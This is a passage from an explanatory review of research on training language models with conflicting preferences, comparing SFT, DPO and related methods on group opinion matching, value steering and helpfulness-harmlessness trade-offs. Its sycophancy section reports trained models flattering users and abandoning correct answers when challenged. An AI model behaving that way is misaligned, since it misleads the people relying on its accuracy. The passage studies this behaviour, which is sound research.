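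The developers trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion, using 1,000 examples by default. After SFT on examples from only one side, the smallest model was right 85% of the time when the prompt asked for that side and 35% when it asked for the other, probably because the request never varied in training. A model that has only seen requests for caution can ignore the request, always choose caution and still reach the lowest possible loss.

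With examples from both sides, the same model averaged 80% after SFT, 76% after DPO and 85% after PFT. SFT and DPO therefore learned most of what PFT did. The small difference between SFT and PFT is less surprising once their losses are compared:

PFT loss = −λ_A log π(y_A | x, p_A) − λ_B log π(y_B | x, p_B)

Here x is the question, p_A and p_B are the two stated preferences, y_A and y_B are the matching answers, and the λs are weights. The model did best with both weights at 1, which makes the PFT loss the sum of the SFT losses for two examples. The loss for ordinary SFT on a shuffled mixture of the same examples has the same minimum. The only difference is that PFT uses both answers to a question in the same update. The developers calculate that updating on one side and then the other differs from the joint update only by terms that shrink with the square of the learning rate. At their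 learning rate of 0.00005, these terms would be tiny in plain gradient descent.

A second dataset gives a better test of whether SFT and DPO fail. Its questions concern hallucination, sycophancy and short-sightedness, and each prompt asks for one of these behaviours or its opposite. In the table, each figure for one-sided training is the average for two models, one trained for each side.

| Questions answered as requested | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
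|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 64% | 71% |
| SFT on one side, tested on that side | 47% | 63% | 97% |
| SFT on one side, tested on the other | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| DPO on one side, tested on that side | 69% | 76% | 84% |
| DPO on one side, tested on the other | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| SFT on both sides | 52% | 68% | 97% |
| DPO on both sides | 63% | 71% | 94% |
| PFT on both sides | 70% | 77% | 97% |

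On Llama, SFT on both sides and PFT both scored 96.67%, and DPO was close behind. PFT has a clear lead only on the Qwen models. But on the smaller of these, one-sided SFT scored 47% on its own side, well below the original model's 60%. This training contained no conflicting preferences, so something else about the SFT run must have lowered accuracy, and it may also explain the poor result for SFT on both sides. PFT's 18-point lead over SFT on this model is therefore weak evidence that SFT works poorly on contradictory preferences.

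The training settings raise further doubts. SFT and PFT ran for three passes over the data and DPO for ten, all at the same learning rate, although DPO usually needs a lower one. A PFT example contains an answer for each side, so if the developers applied the 1,000-example limit to questions rather than answers, PFT trained on twice as many answers as SFT.

One of the published averages is also wrong. The developers report an average of 69.18% for activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations and leaves its weights alone, on the smaller Qwen model. That is almost level with PFT, but the two scores behind the figure average 59%, slightly below the original model. GPT-4o-mini rated free-text answers out of ten for how well they followed the request. On Llama, DPO on both sides did best, scoring 8.93 and 8.30 for the two sides, compared with 8.69 and 8.29 for PFT.

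These experiments measure steerable pluralism, the ability to follow a stated preference. Following a stated preference is a better goal for the contrasts in Value Conflict Dilemma than for those in the second dataset, since hardly anyone wants a model to hallucinate. Neither dataset covers what the model should do when a user states no preference. The developers propose inferring the preference from three of the user's past choices and adding it to the prompt, but new users don't have that history.

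### Training for one set of values at a time

A label doesn't help if no response in the data expresses the wanted side. Zhang and colleagues, who collected *Community Alignment*, showed this by training Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters for one of four sets of values at a time: traditional, secular-rational, self-expression, and survival, which stresses economic and physical security.

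They used 5,463 prompts from PRISM, each with four responses. GPT-4o picked the response that best expressed the target values. SFT trained the model on that response, and DPO then trained the SFT model on three pairs per prompt, with the chosen response preferred over each of the other three. GPT-4o also judged whether the trained model expressed the target values more than the original model did, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The table averages the results over both models and all four targets.

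| Where the four responses came from | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled independently | 51% | 55% |
| 21 models, one response at a time | 55% | 58% |
| One model, asked for four responses with diverse values | 69% | 81% |

The source of the responses mattered more than the training method. When all four responses to a prompt were equally secular, the researchers broke the tie arbitrarily, so many of these labels were noise. With diverse responses, adding DPO raised the win rate for all eight combinations of model and target, including from 70% to 81% for traditional values in the smaller model.

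This comparison favours DPO somewhat, because the DPO models had a second round of training that the SFT models did not. It also used a low β of 0.05, at which the larger model trained for self-expression began to write counting sequences or repeat itself, so the researchers had to raise β to 0.2. Still, DPO's advantage makes sense when every label comes from one judge with one goal, because such data contain no minority preferences to override.

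Zhang and colleagues also put ten prompts with their chosen responses into the system prompt, without changing the model's weights. With diverse responses, this averaged 60%. For self-expression in the larger model it reached 86%, compared with 70% for SFT and 87% for DPO. Showing a capable model what somebody likes can therefore sometimes replace training, though it did little for most of the other targets.

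### A separate model for each group

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of SFT and DPO with labelled groups. They adapted four models with three to eight billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and two versions of Qwen2.5) to each of 13 groups of Americans. Party leaning and gender defined two groups each, and education, income and marital status defined three each. For each group, they trained a separate adapter, which is a small set of weights added to the frozen model.

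The training data came from Pew Research Center surveys. An AI model rewrote each question as a casual message and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. In every preference pair, the chosen reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply for a different one. The researchers used only questions on which the most common answer differed between the groups being compared. For party leaning, this gave 939 questions and 28,170 pairs per group. SFT used the chosen replies, and DPO used the full pairs with β = 0.1. Both methods made one pass over the data, starting from the original model.

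Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on up to 265 new questions. For each question, they identified the answer whose replies the model gave the highest probability per token, and checked whether it was the group's most common answer. Averaged over all groups and models, the two matched 40% of the time for the original models, 45% after SFT and 47% after DPO.

DPO did better than SFT in 42 of the 52 combinations of model and group, SFT did better in eight, and two were ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the 83% that Zhao and colleagues report. The average lead was 2.4 percentage points, or about six questions in 265. Many individual comparisons are therefore too close to be conclusive, especially since the researchers trained each adapter only once, but the consistency across four models makes it unlikely that the overall result is due to chance.

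Match rates could also rise if training made every model favour answers that are popular with everyone. To rule this out, the researchers looked at questions on which two groups have different most common answers. They compared how often a model gave its own group's most common answer with how often models trained for other groups gave it.

| | Models trained for the group | Models trained for another group |
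|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| One-line description of the group in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Both methods taught the models something specific to their group. After DPO, models also became slightly less likely to give other groups' answers. This makes sense because those answers often appear among the rejected replies, which SFT doesn't use.

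Naming the group in the prompt made little difference. The prompts in the PFT experiments described the kind of answer to give, whereas with a label such as "Household income: Low", the model needs to have already learned what people with low incomes think about the question.

#### Unequal gains

Every group's average match rate rose after DPO, but the gains were uneven. These are the three categories in which Zhao and colleagues found a difference in gains too large to be explained by the choice of test questions:

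| Match with the group's modal answer | Original model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 39.1% | 41.7% |
| Women | 39.0% | 47.7% | 48.2% |
| Men | 40.8% | 41.6% | 43.6% |
| Never married | 40.3% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| Married or living with a partner | 40.0% | 44.3% | 44.9% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from about 6 to 12 points under DPO but hardly changed under SFT. SFT left the larger gap between men and women, because DPO helped men slightly more. Neither method is therefore consistently fairer, and a higher average can come mostly from one group.

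Equal amounts of data produced unequal results, but this doesn't show that the method is biased against Republicans or men. Zhao and colleagues point out that some groups' answers may be further from what the original model would say, or less consistent from question to question. Earlier research found that post-training tends to move models towards left-leaning opinions, which could make conservative answers harder to teach. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so Zhao and colleagues suggest repeating it with groups formed at random.

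#### Disagreement inside each group

Training a separate model for each group removes the conflict between groups but not the conflict within them. Zhao and colleagues removed that too, by using only each group's most common answer. If 40% of a group choose one answer, 35% a second and 25% a third, every pair for that question has the first answer as the chosen one. The group's adapter is therefore trained as if everyone had agreed, even though 60% of the group chose a different answer.

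This choice is reasonable for testing whether a model can take a given side, and the researchers don't claim to reproduce the spread of opinion within a group. The choice matters more if a developer presents the adapter as representing the views of Republicans or of people on low incomes. The 60% who gave other answers then lose their influence, as a minority does in pooled training, but they lose it while the pairs are being built, before either loss function has any effect.

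The political groups include independents who lean towards a party but exclude those who don't, and the "previously married" group combines divorced, separated and widowed people. A low-income, never-married Republican woman belongs to four of the groups, whose adapters may give different answers. Someone would still have to decide which to use for her, or how to combine them.

### Side effects on sycophancy and hedging

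Zhao and colleagues also measured whether teaching a model one group's opinions changes its behaviour elsewhere. Their main concern was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. None of the prompts in these tests named a group.

The first set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. An AI judge rated each response from 1 to 5 on how much it affirmed the poster, how far it accepted their version of events, and how much it hedged.

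SFT reduced hedging in all 52 cases, by more than a point. The average hedging rating was 1.9 after SFT and 3.3 after DPO, close to the original models. SFT also made the models less affirming in 81% of cases but more accepting of the author's version of events in 94%. Zhao and colleagues don't count less hedging as harm, since a plain answer can be better than an evasive one. It is still a large, unrequested change in how a model talks to people about their personal lives.

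The training data may explain this result. The researchers asked for replies that argue for one view without hedging and discarded any that hedged. SFT trains the model to imitate the chosen replies, including their bluntness. But the rejected replies were equally blunt, since they came from the same instructions and passed the same filter, so the pairs gave DPO little signal to increase bluntness. Zhao and colleagues suggest another explanation, that DPO's reference model keeps the trained model closer to its starting point. Both could be true. Running DPO with hedged rejected replies would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the chosen and rejected replies would then differ in bluntness as well as opinion.

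DPO has a smaller advantage on the factual tests. In one, the user casts doubt on the right answer or suggests a wrong one, which lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points after SFT and 5.1 after DPO. In another, the user responds to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one on 13.7% of questions after SFT and 12.2% after DPO. Llama was an exception in both tests. It gave up correct answers 23% of the time after DPO and 18% after SFT.

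Some effects depended on which group's preferences the model was trained on. After DPO, Republican-trained versions of all four models affirmed Reddit posters less than the original models did, and Democrat-trained versions of three models affirmed them more. One poster had left work for five hours to be with a grandmother in hospital, and a supervisor later complained about the poster's long lunch breaks. The Democrat-trained model blamed the employer, while the Republican-trained model defended workplace rules.

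The most similar item in the training data asked whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans. The models may therefore have carried over a view about work and family rather than flattering the user. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that similarity alone can't prove that this item caused the replies.

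The measures often move in opposite directions, so a single sycophancy score would hide much of this. When the researchers averaged their seven measures for each trained model, about half of the movement cancelled out.

### When SFT changes a model more than DPO

DPO does not always outperform SFT when the goal is one-sided. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the priority three models give to one value at a time, such as security, achievement or conformity. They trained a separate adapter for each value and compared SFT with DPO.

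For SFT, the training examples were survey questions in which the model rates a statement from 1 to 6. The researchers set the rating to 1 for every statement about the target value and kept the model's original ratings for statements about the other nine values. They tested the models on posts from the same Reddit forum that Zhao and colleagues used. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to answer that the refusal was wrong.

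Their main measure adds the increase in the probability of the expected verdict to the decrease in the probability of the opposite verdict, with half credit for a neutral verdict. A shift of ten percentage points from the opposite verdict to the expected one therefore counts as 20.

| Average shift in the expected direction | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | −3.6 |
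| Qwen3 8B | 18.5 | 0.3 |

SFT changed all three models more than DPO did, but the two methods learned from different examples. DPO's pairs contained no ratings. Each pair had a statement in favour of a value and a statement against it. DPO trained the model to prefer statements against the target value and statements in favour of the other nine, whereas SFT held the ratings of those nine steady. Because the experiment compares two whole training procedures, it can't show that the SFT loss is better at teaching values. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, SFT trained on the chosen half of the same pairs that DPO used.

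The wording of the data had a large effect even when the method stayed the same. SFT lowered the models' ratings of conformity but moved their verdicts on Reddit posts slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that the conformity statements mostly described following rules and showing restraint, while statements about other values described things people actively do. Rewriting the conformity statements in more active terms improved the result by 5 to 7 points and made it positive for all three models. Rewriting the statements about universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) in more passive terms lowered Qwen's result from 14.6 to −11.8. That 26-point change is larger than the average difference between SFT and DPO on any of the models.

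### One answer or the whole spread

The group experiments don't contradict the finding that SFT matches a country's spread of opinion better than DPO, because they had a different goal. Zhao and colleagues wanted each model to give its group's most common answer, and every training pair favoured that answer, so DPO's sharpening moves the model towards the goal. In the country experiments, sharpening moved the models away from the spread of opinion they were meant to match.

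For example, suppose developers train on the group that splits 40/35/25, drawing the chosen answers in these proportions and the rejected ones at random from the other answers, as in the country experiments. When its loss is minimised, SFT gives the three answers 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. DPO with β = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities, gives them about 79%, 21% and 1% of the time. Both models give the group's most common answer most often, so both get a perfect score for matching the modal answer, but only SFT matches the group's proportions.

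In practice, training never reaches exactly these figures, which can favour DPO on the modal-answer test. An SFT model that hits its target puts the most common answer only five points ahead of the second, so a small error can reverse their order. With DPO the gap is 58 points, so a reversal is much less likely. In Zhao and colleagues' pairs, the second and third answers are never the chosen reply, so the target for both methods is to give the modal answer every time. DPO's advantage then has to come from how quickly and precisely it moves the model to that target.

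The rejected replies probably help with that. They have the same topic, style and length as the chosen ones but argue for a different answer, so comparing the two isolates the opinion. SFT raises the probability of the whole reply, and much of what it learns is how the replies are written. The large drop in hedging after SFT fits this explanation. So does the experiment with diverse responses, in which DPO gained most when the chosen and rejected responses expressed clearly different values.

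## Experiments with objectives that pull apart

Telling a model which side to take helps when different people want different answers, but it helps less when the same people want two things at once, such as an assistant that is both helpful and harmless. If annotators compare two responses on each criterion separately, they may prefer one for its helpfulness and the other for its harmlessness. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, compared quality with brevity in 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In 60% of the pairs, the higher-quality summary was the longer one.

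Unlike anonymous votes, each label in these data identifies the objective it applies to, so developers can compute a separate DPO loss for each objective and then choose how to combine the losses.

### What a weight does to a contested pair

The simplest method adds the losses with fixed weights that sum to one:

combined loss = w₁ × (DPO loss for objective 1) + w₂ × (DPO loss for objective 2)

If the two objectives rank the two responses in opposite orders, this loss is the same as the loss for a split vote, with the weights in place of the vote shares. DPO therefore exaggerates the difference between the weights, as it does with vote shares. If β = 0.1, the responses start out equally likely and one objective has a weight of 0.55, a model that minimises the loss gives the response that ranks higher on that objective 88% of the time. A developer who sets the weight on helpfulness to 0.7,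 hoping for a mostly helpful compromise, would get a model that almost always gives the more helpful response.

Zhanhui Zhou and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which combines rewards instead of losses. They first train a reward model on the second objective, then run a modified DPO on the pairs for the first. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, give the loss in this form:

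MODPO loss = −log σ( [h − (1 − w) × m] / w )

Here w is the weight on the first objective, h is the gap between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and m is the gap between their rewards on the second objective. The loss is lowest when h equals w times the log-odds of the first objective's labels plus (1 − w) times m.

Suppose 95% of helpfulness labels favour a detailed answer, 70% of harmlessness labels favour a guarded one, and the two objectives have equal weight. Adding the losses averages the percentages, so the model predicts 62.5% support for the detailed answer. MODPO averages the log-odds instead, which gives 74%, so strong preferences count for more. Each choice of weights needs its own training run.

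*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) notes that a model that maximises a weighted sum of rewards, with all the weights positive, is Pareto-optimal even when the objectives conflict. This means that no other model can do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Training can still take a poor route towards such a model, or stop before reaching it.

### Why one objective can get worse

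Each loss has a gradient, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Weighted training moves the model against w₁g₁ + w₂g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients. A small step of size η changes the first loss by about

−η × ( w₁ |g₁|² + w₂ g₁·g₂ )

The first term in the brackets always helps objective 1. The second hurts it when the dot product g₁·g₂ is negative, meaning that the gradients point in broadly opposite directions. If the negative term is larger in magnitude, objective 1 gets worse even though the training data includes its labels.

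Chen and colleagues give an example with two prompts, each with two possible responses. The two objectives disagree about both prompts and have weights of 0.05 and 0.95. Their initial gradients are (1, −1.76) and (−1, 0.24), so the weighted sum is (−0.90, 0.14). A gradient descent step on the weighted loss raises the first loss from 1.41 to 1.47 and lowers the second from 0.41 to 0.37.

A different step would lower both losses, even though the objectives rank every pair in opposite orders. The model already leans towards objective 2's choice on the second prompt, so moving back towards objective 1's choice there would raise objective 2's loss only slightly. The same step can move the model towards objective 2's choice on the first prompt. Each objective's loss would fall more on one prompt than it would rise on the other.

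### Adjusting each update

Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, looks for such steps. It builds on an earlier technique called conflict-averse gradient descent and needs no reward model. Each update works as follows:

1. Compute the DPO loss and gradient for each objective on a batch of preference pairs.
2. Add the gradients with the developer's weights. Call the result g₀.
3. Consider all steps that differ from g₀ by at most c times its length, where c is a setting between 0 and 1. Find the one that does most for the objective that benefits least. The solution is g₀ plus a correction, which is itself a mixture of the objectives' gradients.
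4. Clip the mixture, so that no objective's share in the correction exceeds the weight the developer gave it.
5. Rescale the clipped mixture to c times the length of g₀, add it to g₀, and move the model against the total.

The clipping in step 4 is new. Without it, the correction in the example gives a share of 0.69 to the objective that the developer weighted at 0.05. Clipping cuts this to 0.05 and leaves the other objective's share at 0.31. The losses then develop like this:

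| | Objective 1 (weight 0.05) | Objective 2 (weight 0.95) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted DPO, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Correction without clipping, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted DPO, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Correction without clipping, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

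Only the unclipped version improves both objectives in the first step, but like the others, it makes objective 1 worse in the long run. RACO's first step worsens objective 1 more than weighted DPO's does. Clipping keeps the method in line with the developer's weights, but the first step then no longer improves both objectives.

Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO converges, it converges to a critical point of the weighted loss, where the gradient is zero. At such a point, to a first approximation, no small change to the model can improve every objective at once. They also prove that, with two objectives, clipping never reduces the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss at each step. The proofs assume gradients computed on the whole dataset, but actual training uses small batches.

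The guarantee doesn't show that RACO is better than weighted DPO, which also moves towards critical points of the same loss. The example has only one critical point, with losses of 3.00 and 0.05, so both methods would end there if training continued. After 100 steps, RACO has moved less far towards it. A language model's loss has many critical points, and the two methods may reach different ones, but only experiments can show whether RACO's are better.

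#### RACO against weighted DPO

On the Reddit summaries, Chen and colleagues compared RACO with weighted DPO and with AMoPO, another method that combines weighted losses without a reward model. With Qwen3-4B and unequal weights, the two baselines generally improved the objective with the larger weight and worsened the other, while RACO improved both. With Llama-3.1-8B and a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved brevity.

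These results measure how strongly the models favoured the better summary and the shorter summary in 2,000 held-out pairs. When the objectives disagree about a pair, the two measures always add up to one, so no model can raise both for that pair. RACO's gain on both measures must therefore come from pairs in which the better summary is also the shorter one.

The safety results are more mixed. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared answers to risky prompts. RACO beat both baselines at every weight for the instruction-tuned Qwen model. For the base version of Qwen and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3, RACO's win rate was below 50% in six of 12 comparisons, all with harmlessness weighted at least as heavily as helpfulness. Chen and colleagues explain that RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness, but a developer who had set the harmlessness weight to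 0.8 might not want that trade.

### One objective after another

Developers often add objectives in stages, because retraining from scratch for each new dataset is expensive. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) studied how training on a later objective affects the earlier one. They ran DPO on one objective and then on a second, in both orders, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and β = 0.3. The second stage used the model from the first as its reference model.

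The table gives the share of test pairs on which the trained model favoured the chosen response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

| Dataset and order | First objective after stage 1 | First objective after stage 2 | Second objective after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: harmless, then helpful | 67% | 61% | 58% |
| Anthropic: helpful, then harmless | 66% | 55% | 60% |
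| HelpSteer2: verbose, then coherent | 86% | 80% | 60% |
| HelpSteer2: coherent, then verbose | 66% | 57% | 84% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 96% | 96% | 59% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 67% | 57% | 95% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, then honest | 85% | 88% | 86% |
| UltraFeedback: honest, then instruction-following | 82% | 84% | 88% |

Forgetting was partial in five of the eight runs and absent in the other three. Harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF persisted because its signal was very strong, since many of those pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. The two UltraFeedback objectives reinforced each other. Training on honesty raised the instruction-following score to 86% before training on that objective began.

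On Anthropic's data, training on harmlessness first gave slightly better final scores on both objectives, but the gaps were about two points, which is small for 1,000 test pairs and one run per order. The study doesn't include a model trained on both objectives together, so it's unclear how much of the loss comes from training in stages.

A model can forget some of its earlier training even when its average margin rises. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled while the share of pairs that had improved fell from 67% to 57%, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. When training followed the same order on Anthropic's data, the losses were largest among the helpfulness pairs that the model had learned best.

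These results all concern loosely related objectives. Bhandari and colleagues found no pair with exactly reversed labels in any of the four settings, so their results cannot show how forgetting would differ if the second stage contradicted the first pair by pair. The formula for the minimum of the DPO loss gives a prediction for that case. If 70% of the first stage's labels favour response A, 70% of the second stage's favour B, and both stages use the same β, the second stage would divide the odds of A over B by the same factor that the first multiplied them by. The model would end exactly where it began, with the first stage's training completely forgotten and no gain on either objective.

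#### Measuring the conflict between gradients

To find the cause of the forgetting, Bhandari and colleagues measured the angle between the two objectives' gradients during the second stage. The cosine of this angle is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The average cosine for each of the eight runs was between −0.007 and 0.028. They conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause, and suggest that the cause may instead be indirect drift or the lack of further training on the earlier data.

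The gradient cosines may be too insensitive to show whether the objectives conflict. They were also close to zero for the UltraFeedback objectives, which clearly help each other. On Anthropic's data, training on harmlessness alone reduced the helpfulness score to 38%, and training on helpfulness alone reduced the harmlessness score to 41%, so those objectives did pull the model in different directions. Random noise in small batches moves cosines towards zero, and each average is based on only five to eight measurements.

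### Whether to discard contested pairs

If contested pairs cause trouble, developers could drop them and train on the rest. Experiments with images and text had opposite results, mainly because researchers treated the labels differently.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, worked with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text. Each training pair of images had a human preference and four automatic scores, for aesthetics, overall quality and two measures of how well the image suits the prompt. Ordinary DPO used only the human preference. Multi-reward conditional DPO (MCDPO) also gave the model the result on each criterion, for example "wins on aesthetics, loses on matching the prompt". When generating an image, the user asks for a win on every criterion.

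All the models in the table were trained on the same number of pairs. The figures are their win rates against the original model when six automatic judges compared the images.

| Method and training pairs | Average of six judges | Lowest of six judges |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 67% | 60% |
| DPO, only pairs without conflicts | 79% | 63% |
| DPO, only conflicting pairs | 59% | 56% |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 81% | 58% |
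| MCDPO, only conflicting pairs | 77% | 56% |

Training ordinary DPO only on conflicting pairs reduced the average from 66.7% to 59.0%, a relative drop of 11.5%. MCDPO reached 77% on conflicting pairs, well above ordinary DPO on any mixture that included them. But like ordinary DPO, it did better on random pairs than on conflicting ones, so conflicts were harder to learn from even with labelled criteria.

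The methods rank differently in the last column. In every row, the lowest score came from CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and ordinary DPO with the conflicts removed did best on CLIP. MCDPO's higher average came largely from aesthetics and overall quality. Filtering also had a built-in advantage, because four of the six judges had also been used to decide which pairs counted as free of conflict.

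Some of MCDPO's lead comes from changes unrelated to conflicting preferences. MCDPO adds components to the model and steers each image away from what the model has learned to associate with losing. A version with the same components, trained only on the human preference, averaged 73.5%, about halfway between ordinary DPO and MCDPO.

For text, *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that removing conflicts made results worse. Its method, OGC-DPO, chooses which labels to buy on a limited budget. It treats helpfulness and harmlessness labels as separate purchases, even for the same pair of responses. It prioritises labels that would probably both contradict the model's current preference and add information missing from earlier labels for that objective.

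Vu and colleagues tested three models with three to nine billion parameters on three datasets, using reward models instead of human annotators. Of the pairs that OGC-DPO selected, 50% to 60% were conflicting on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29% to 44% on UltraFeedback and 58% to 80% on HelpSteer. When they excluded conflicting pairs and used the same budget for other pairs, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

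The method picks so many contested pairs because they reliably produce large updates. When helpfulness favours one response and harmlessness the other, the model's preference can't match both labels, so at least one label will contradict it. However, a large update isn't always useful. The method may also collect only one of the two labels, so the result shows that contested pairs can be worth labelling, but not that training on both opposing labels is better than training on one.

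For the test that excluded conflicts, Vu and colleagues report only average rewards, so a loss or gain on the weakest objective could be hidden there. They do report the weakest objective when comparing ways of choosing labels, and it sometimes differs much more than the average:

| PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen3.5-9B | Average reward | Reward on the weaker objective |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of labels | 9.4 | 5.4 |
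| ActiveDPO, which ignores objectives when choosing pairs | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| OGC-DPO | 10.7 | 6.7 |

ActiveDPO improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and most of that reduction is not visible in the average. OGC-DPO had the highest average in all nine combinations and the best result on the weakest objective in seven.

The image and text findings are consistent if the effect of a contested pair depends on whether the training method uses labels tied to specific objectives. Ordinary DPO has a single label for each pair, so a contested pair trains the model to get worse on some criterion, and removing the pair helps. With separate labels, the same pair provides information about each objective. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by changing only the labelling and keeping the model, data and evaluation the same.

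#### Reducing their weight instead

Developers can also keep contested pairs but count them less. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, consider cases where people's preferences conflict with a score for each response, such as its length or its correctness. They ask whether DPO will make the score worse, and propose a test that developers can run before training:

ρ = (total improvement in the score across agreeing pairs) / (total deterioration across conflicting pairs)

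Improvement and deterioration here are measured by the difference in score between the chosen and rejected responses. If ρ is at least 1, the agreeing pairs should make up for the conflicting ones, and ordinary DPO is enough. If ρ is below 1, Liu and Yan's method, CoDPO, reduces the average weight of the conflicting pairs to ρ, with the largest reductions for the most severe conflicts. It also adjusts the loss during training if the score continues to deteriorate.

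In HelpSteer2, for example, people preferred the longer response in 57% of pairs. The word counts that follow are invented. If the chosen response were 100 words longer in those conflicting pairs and 100 words shorter in the rest, ρ would be 43/57, or 0.75, and DPO would make the model wordier. If the chosen response were only 60 words longer in the conflicting pairs and the rest stayed the same, ρ would be 1.26 and no correction would be necessary, so the size of the conflicts matters as much as their number.

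The test was right on all six datasets that Liu and Yan tried. PKU-SafeRLHF was the only one that needed no correction, and DPO caused hardly any deterioration there. On the four datasets in their main comparison, CoDPO reduced the deterioration while keeping most of what DPO learned about preferences, and it balanced the two better than deleting the conflicting pairs did. The formula relies on small updates and on conditions at the start of training, so the method needs the later adjustment. The method also gives the score priority over people's preferences, which is easier to justify when the score measures correctness than when it measures length.

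### Real trade-offs and missing answers

In a contested pair, each response is better than the other on one criterion, but a third response might satisfy both. For example, a long, accurate summary is better on quality than a short, inaccurate one and worse on brevity. A short, accurate summary would satisfy both criteria.

Tsoi and Dönmez measured how often helpfulness conflicts with other objectives, and then used MODPO to see which of them a model could improve together. For HelpSteer, where people had rated the responses, the two measurements largely agreed:

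| Objective paired with helpfulness | Pairs in conflict | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3% | All |
| Coherence | 7% | All |
| Complexity | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Longer answers | 23% | Only with 0.9 on helpfulness |
| Shorter answers | 77% | None |

Correctness and coherence hardly conflict with helpfulness, so a developer who asked users to choose between them would be offering a false choice. But in these data brevity does conflict with helpfulness, and answers went steadily from shorter to more helpful as the weight changed.

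Except for shorter answers, these conflict rates are much lower than the 58% to 80% that Vu and colleagues found on HelpSteer. They counted a pair as conflicting if any two of five objectives disagreed, and they looked only at pairs their method had selected. A conflict rate therefore means little unless we know how many objectives were compared and how the pairs were chosen.

On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated the responses, helpfulness conflicted with honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following in only 16% to 19% of pairs, but training made the second objective worse at every weight. Much of this apparent trade-off came from the way the models wrote. Some averaged about 970 words per response and nearly always repeated themselves. When Tsoi and Dönmez had the same models write new responses with limits on repetition, the scores for both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15, on a scale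 where typical HelpSteer scores were 0.6 to 0.7. The same reward model scored both sets of responses, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better answers and how much from the reward model penalising repetition.

Better training can also improve both objectives at once. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained separate DPO models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and two more with the labels switched. They subtracted the weights of the unhelpful model from those of the helpful one to get a direction for helpfulness, did the same for harmlessness, and added both directions to the original model. With three different original models, the combined model scored higher on both objectives than one trained with DPO on a single set of labels that put safety first. For Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness was 2.0 against 0.7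 and harmlessness 3.3 against −0.4. Part of the gain may come from moving further from the original model, since each direction is the difference between two models trained in opposite ways.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict only on some prompts. Chen and colleagues show answers from two RACO models, one trained with equal weights on the two objectives and the other with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness. Both gave useful advice to a user who had accidentally kicked a classmate and pretended otherwise. Both refused to write an explicit sex scene, but the equal-weight model offered to write a romantic scene instead. For many users, that offer is better than a bare refusal. No such alternative can fully satisfy someone who wants working instructions for a bomb, because the details they want are the harmful part.

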